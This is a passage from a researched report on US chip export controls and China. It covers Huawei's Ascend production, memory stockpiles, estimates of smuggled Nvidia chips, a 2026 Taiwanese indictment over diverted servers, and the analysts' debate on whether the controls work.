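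The Nanjing plant makes chips of 16 nanometres and older, which I-Connect007's *TSMC and South Korean Rivals Lose U.S. Fast-Track Export Privileges for China* (2025) called mature. But US controls on advanced production begin at 16 nanometres, so the plant falls just inside them. On the day its permission ran out, TSMC announced an annual licence that again let suppliers ship to Nanjing without applying one by one, in a statement given in Cao's *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (2025). The licence replaced a permanent permission, and Washington can decline to renew it.

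In June 2025 Taiwan added 601 organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, to its export control list, the first time it had used the list against major Chinese companies. News reports described this as a ban on doing business with the listed organisations without a licence, but the official statement required a permit only for controlled items, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025).

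The listing doesn't apply to subsidiaries registered in mainland China, through which many Taiwanese companies operate there. According to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025), most local technology firms declined to comment but told the *Economic Daily News* that they had already stopped shipping to Huawei or moved away from it after the US restrictions. A Bloomberg analyst expected no material effect on either side. The listing mattered more as a sign that Taipei was willing to name Chinese companies itself.

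On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people over AI servers sent to China. The servers came from Super Micro, an American manufacturer, and contained Nvidia's B300 processors, which the United States bans companies from selling to China. The accused include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch.

The prosecutors relied on the companies' own sales rules. A buyer had to be on an Nvidia-approved list, prove who would use the servers and promise not to resell them. An order for more than eight servers also required a site inspection. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a Taiwanese company called Flying Tiger Technology got onto the list and ordered 130 servers for a data centre that lacked the electricity to run them. The prosecutors say the Nvidia manager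 told the company that the required checks were complete.

Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China and Taiwanese authorities seized the other 56. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that 50 servers went to China through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities, and Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

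The main charges are breach of trust and forgery. In an AFP story carried by The Korea Times (2026), the prosecutors said that breaking the US limits on AI chips is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so they based their case on the lies the defendants allegedly told Nvidia and Super Micro.

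## Did he think the controls were working, and what does the evidence show?

In the recovered posts, Nystedt never says whether he thought the controls were working. The closest he comes is an April 2025 thread relaying a SemiAnalysis study of the CloudMatrix 384, a large AI computer that Huawei built from its own Ascend processors. The thread's main claims all come from SemiAnalysis.

### The CloudMatrix thread

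According to the thread, the CloudMatrix performs about 300 petaflops, or 300,000 trillion operations a second. That is almost double the performance of Nvidia's competing system at the time, the GB200 NVL72, but the CloudMatrix uses 3.9 times the power. Also according to the thread, TSMC had made most of Huawei's Ascend chips, Samsung had supplied their memory, and Chinese firms could easily buy chipmaking equipment. These are SemiAnalysis's judgements, and the recovered text doesn't show whether Nystedt agreed with them.

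*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) now gives the power use as 4.1 times Nvidia's, so SemiAnalysis probably revised the number after Nystedt posted.

Huawei wins this comparison by using more chips. The CloudMatrix has 384, about 5.3 times as many as the 72 in Nvidia's system. Each Huawei chip does about a third as much work as an Nvidia chip, so the whole system does roughly 1.8 times as much. The study's power figures imply a slightly smaller lead of about 1.6 times, since they show the CloudMatrix using 4.1 times the power overall and 2.5 times as much for each operation.

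Adding chips helps only if they can exchange results quickly. Nvidia joins its 72 processors with copper cables, which carry very fast signals only a short distance, so the whole group sits in one rack. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, 12 for processors and four for the switches that connect them, and uses 6,912 optical transceivers to send data as light. Nvidia announced a similar 256-processor system in 2022 but never put it into production, because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had more reason to accept those drawbacks, because it was short of good chips and China had added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has.

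The approach gets harder as the system grows. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the computing power behind AI, found that any chip in the CloudMatrix can reach any other at the full speed of its links, which is less than half the speed of Nvidia's. In Huawei's next system, with 8,192 chips, distant chips have to share connections that may become congested. Its performance will depend heavily on whether software can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips.

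Patel, Nishball and Xie don't treat the CloudMatrix as proof that China can do without foreign suppliers. They wrote that every Ascend 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained the TSMC silicon that Huawei got through Sophgo. Samsung supplied much of the memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. They alleged that memory still reached China afterwards because the ban covered loose stacks but not finished chips that contained them. They said a Taiwanese design company had the stacks packaged beside a cheap processor, using solder weak enough for Chinese buyers to remove them easily.

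The thread could support opposite conclusions about the controls. Their gaps were large enough for Huawei to build an impressive machine, but the machine depended on parts that better enforcement could cut off. SemiAnalysis wanted those gaps closed.

### His own comments

In late May 2025 Nystedt suggested that new US licence requirements for selling chip-design software to China might be a response to China's controls on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts. The US government had just told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which dominate the market for this software, that they needed the licences. Engineers need the software to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip.

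Later events fit his suggestion well. Washington lifted the software limits in early July, after agreeing with Beijing on a framework under which China would approve rare-earth exports. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also linked the return of Nvidia's chip sales to those shipments. This doesn't prove that retaliation was the original motive, since a government can trade away a measure it adopted for another reason. His comment was also about why Washington had imposed a control, not whether controls slow China down.

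In a February 2025 thread, Nystedt called tariffs on semiconductors almost always the wrong tool. Someone could oppose tariffs, which tax imports, and still support export controls, so the thread isn't evidence of his view of the controls.

According to insideHPC's notice, the November 2025 podcast covered US-China tensions, competition in chips and AI, and China's dominance in rare earths. The notice quotes none of his answers.

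### Memory as the bottleneck

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis judged the controls to be working better than its April study had suggested. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, up from 507,000 in 2024, but that it was relying on stockpiles. China had collected 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in addition to TSMC's silicon. Samsung had shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the US memory controls and their taking full effect.

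An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of memory. The analysts expected the foreign supply to run out around the end of 2025, and CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than five million with unlimited memory. They concluded that the controls "have been effective", and noted that Beijing's requests in trade talks concerned memory, not lithography machines or access to TSMC.

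Huawei seems to have avoided the predicted fall. Epoch AI's September 2026 report estimated that the company would make 1.5 million Ascends that year, in four groups:

| Ascend chips in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | remaining foreign stockpile and stacks smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | other smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

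SemiAnalysis was therefore about right on how many chips Chinese high-bandwidth memory could support, but it underestimated the total. The stockpile lasted longer than it had expected, and Huawei designed a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that probably needs no high-bandwidth memory. The 950PR has half the 910C's memory speed, so it is better suited to processing a user's question than to writing the answer.

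Counting chips also makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia in computing power than it is. Epoch AI compares different models by converting them into "H100-equivalents", based on each chip's calculating speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million expected from Nvidia in 2026.

Huawei can't make enough AI chips even for China. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling them abroad. DeepSeek reportedly wants at least 160,000 of the more capable Ascend 950DT for a data centre in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, 2026), which is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DTs for the year. DeepSeek plans to use them to run its models and doesn't currently plan to train on them.

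### Smuggled chips and China's largest data centres

Chinese companies also get Nvidia chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways and blended the results. For the first, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, shipments that never arrived, and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It guessed that investigators catch about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10% to 80%. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000.

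Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. One concerns servers from Super Micro, and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres appear to hold far fewer Nvidia chips than it imported. If the Megaspeed chips turn out to be outside China, the first estimate will fall substantially.

Earlier estimates are similar, but they add little independent support. Epoch AI based much of its dealer calculation on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The newsletter ChinaTalk had already used the same work to reach its total of 452,000. Trade statistics are a better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

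If the central estimate is right, the controls failed to stop a large number of chips from reaching China. But 660,000 H100-equivalents was only about 3% of the world's stock, roughly what the American company xAI had. The estimate also leaves out Nvidia processors that Chinese companies use abroad by renting them, a practice US rules generally allow. SemiAnalysis reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained its Seed models on cloud servers in the United States.

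Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what China can build with chips of its own design. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to count the cooling units on the site's buildings, then estimates how much heat the units could remove, how much power the computers could draw, and how many chips that power would support. It estimates that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are running in three buildings, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% (range 3% to 12%) of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world.

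Horinger is growing, but not fast enough to change this conclusion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a fourth building will bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents this month, and a fifth will bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. Of the other Chinese sites Epoch AI has found, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

The 7% figure compares only two sites. Nationally, Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, made the silicon for most of the early 910Cs, so part of Horinger's capacity probably comes from TSMC too.

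### Do the controls hold China back or speed it up?

Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, has made one of the most detailed cases that the controls hold China back. He worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, so he is partly defending his own work. His *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap would grow to 17 times by late 2027. It also found that Huawei's 2026 chips would be weaker than its 910C. According to Epoch AI, Huawei shrank the pieces of silicon in each chip because SMIC, which now has to make them, spoils too many large ones.

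McGuire then asked whether Huawei could make up the difference by producing more chips. He assumed it would make 800,000 in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, well above most forecasts at the time. Even so, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. On the same assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable racks from Nvidia. Nystedt's thread compared a single system from each company and did not account for how few Huawei could build.

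Huawei's production is rising, but it is shrinking as a share of Nvidia's because Nvidia's is rising faster. McGuire argues that the relative figure matters more, because the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown about fourfold each year.

Having fewer chips also doesn't necessarily mean having worse AI. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors but level with China in AI models. If that rating is right, the controls have so far set China back much less in models than in hardware, perhaps partly because of smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. McGuire and SemiAnalysis reply that Chinese developers would have done better with more chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint.

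Nvidia argues that the controls are speeding up China's self-reliance. Tom's Hardware quoted the complaint, apparently from Jensen Huang, that US export policy had "already largely backfired" by giving up such a large market. Huang has also called the move to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, but its argument has a plausible mechanism. Part of Nvidia's strength is its software, which has improved for years because the best AI developers keep finding its faults. The controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, where they could help improve Huawei's software in the same way, according to Epoch AI.

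Chinese developers have so far made little progress in replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Developers in China still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it.

SemiAnalysis replies that China wanted its own chips before the US controls existed and will keep building them whatever Nvidia sells. On this view, more Nvidia chips would only fill China's shortage until its own production caught up. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

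Beijing's conduct supports the claim that it wants self-reliance for its own sake. McGuire thought its resistance to the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. SemiAnalysis thought it was a mistake that Beijing would reverse once Huawei ran out of memory, though it acknowledged that it could be brinkmanship. But Beijing also obstructed the much better H200. It told companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly outside China, while the US licences required them to keep the chips inside the country. Beijing was apparently willing to accept a shortage to protect Huawei's market, which makes it hard to blame Nvidia's lost sales on Washington alone.

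The two sides are partly arguing about different controls. Nvidia is complaining about the controls on finished chips, which do leave customers for Huawei. The limits on memory and equipment stop Huawei from supplying them all, but McGuire (2025) doesn't think those limits are tight enough. In *Protecting the Foundation*, he told Congress that the equipment controls were "working—but not well enough", and blamed gaps, loopholes and inconsistent implementation. He pointed out that Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell many tools and parts to China's most advanced plants and service the machines there. He thought a plant with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, a technology from 2004.

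China could therefore become much more self-reliant without closing the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, or about 3% measured by memory speed. In a much more optimistic case, where China's production of memory for AI chips grows eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei's output that year would still be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's likely 2028 output.
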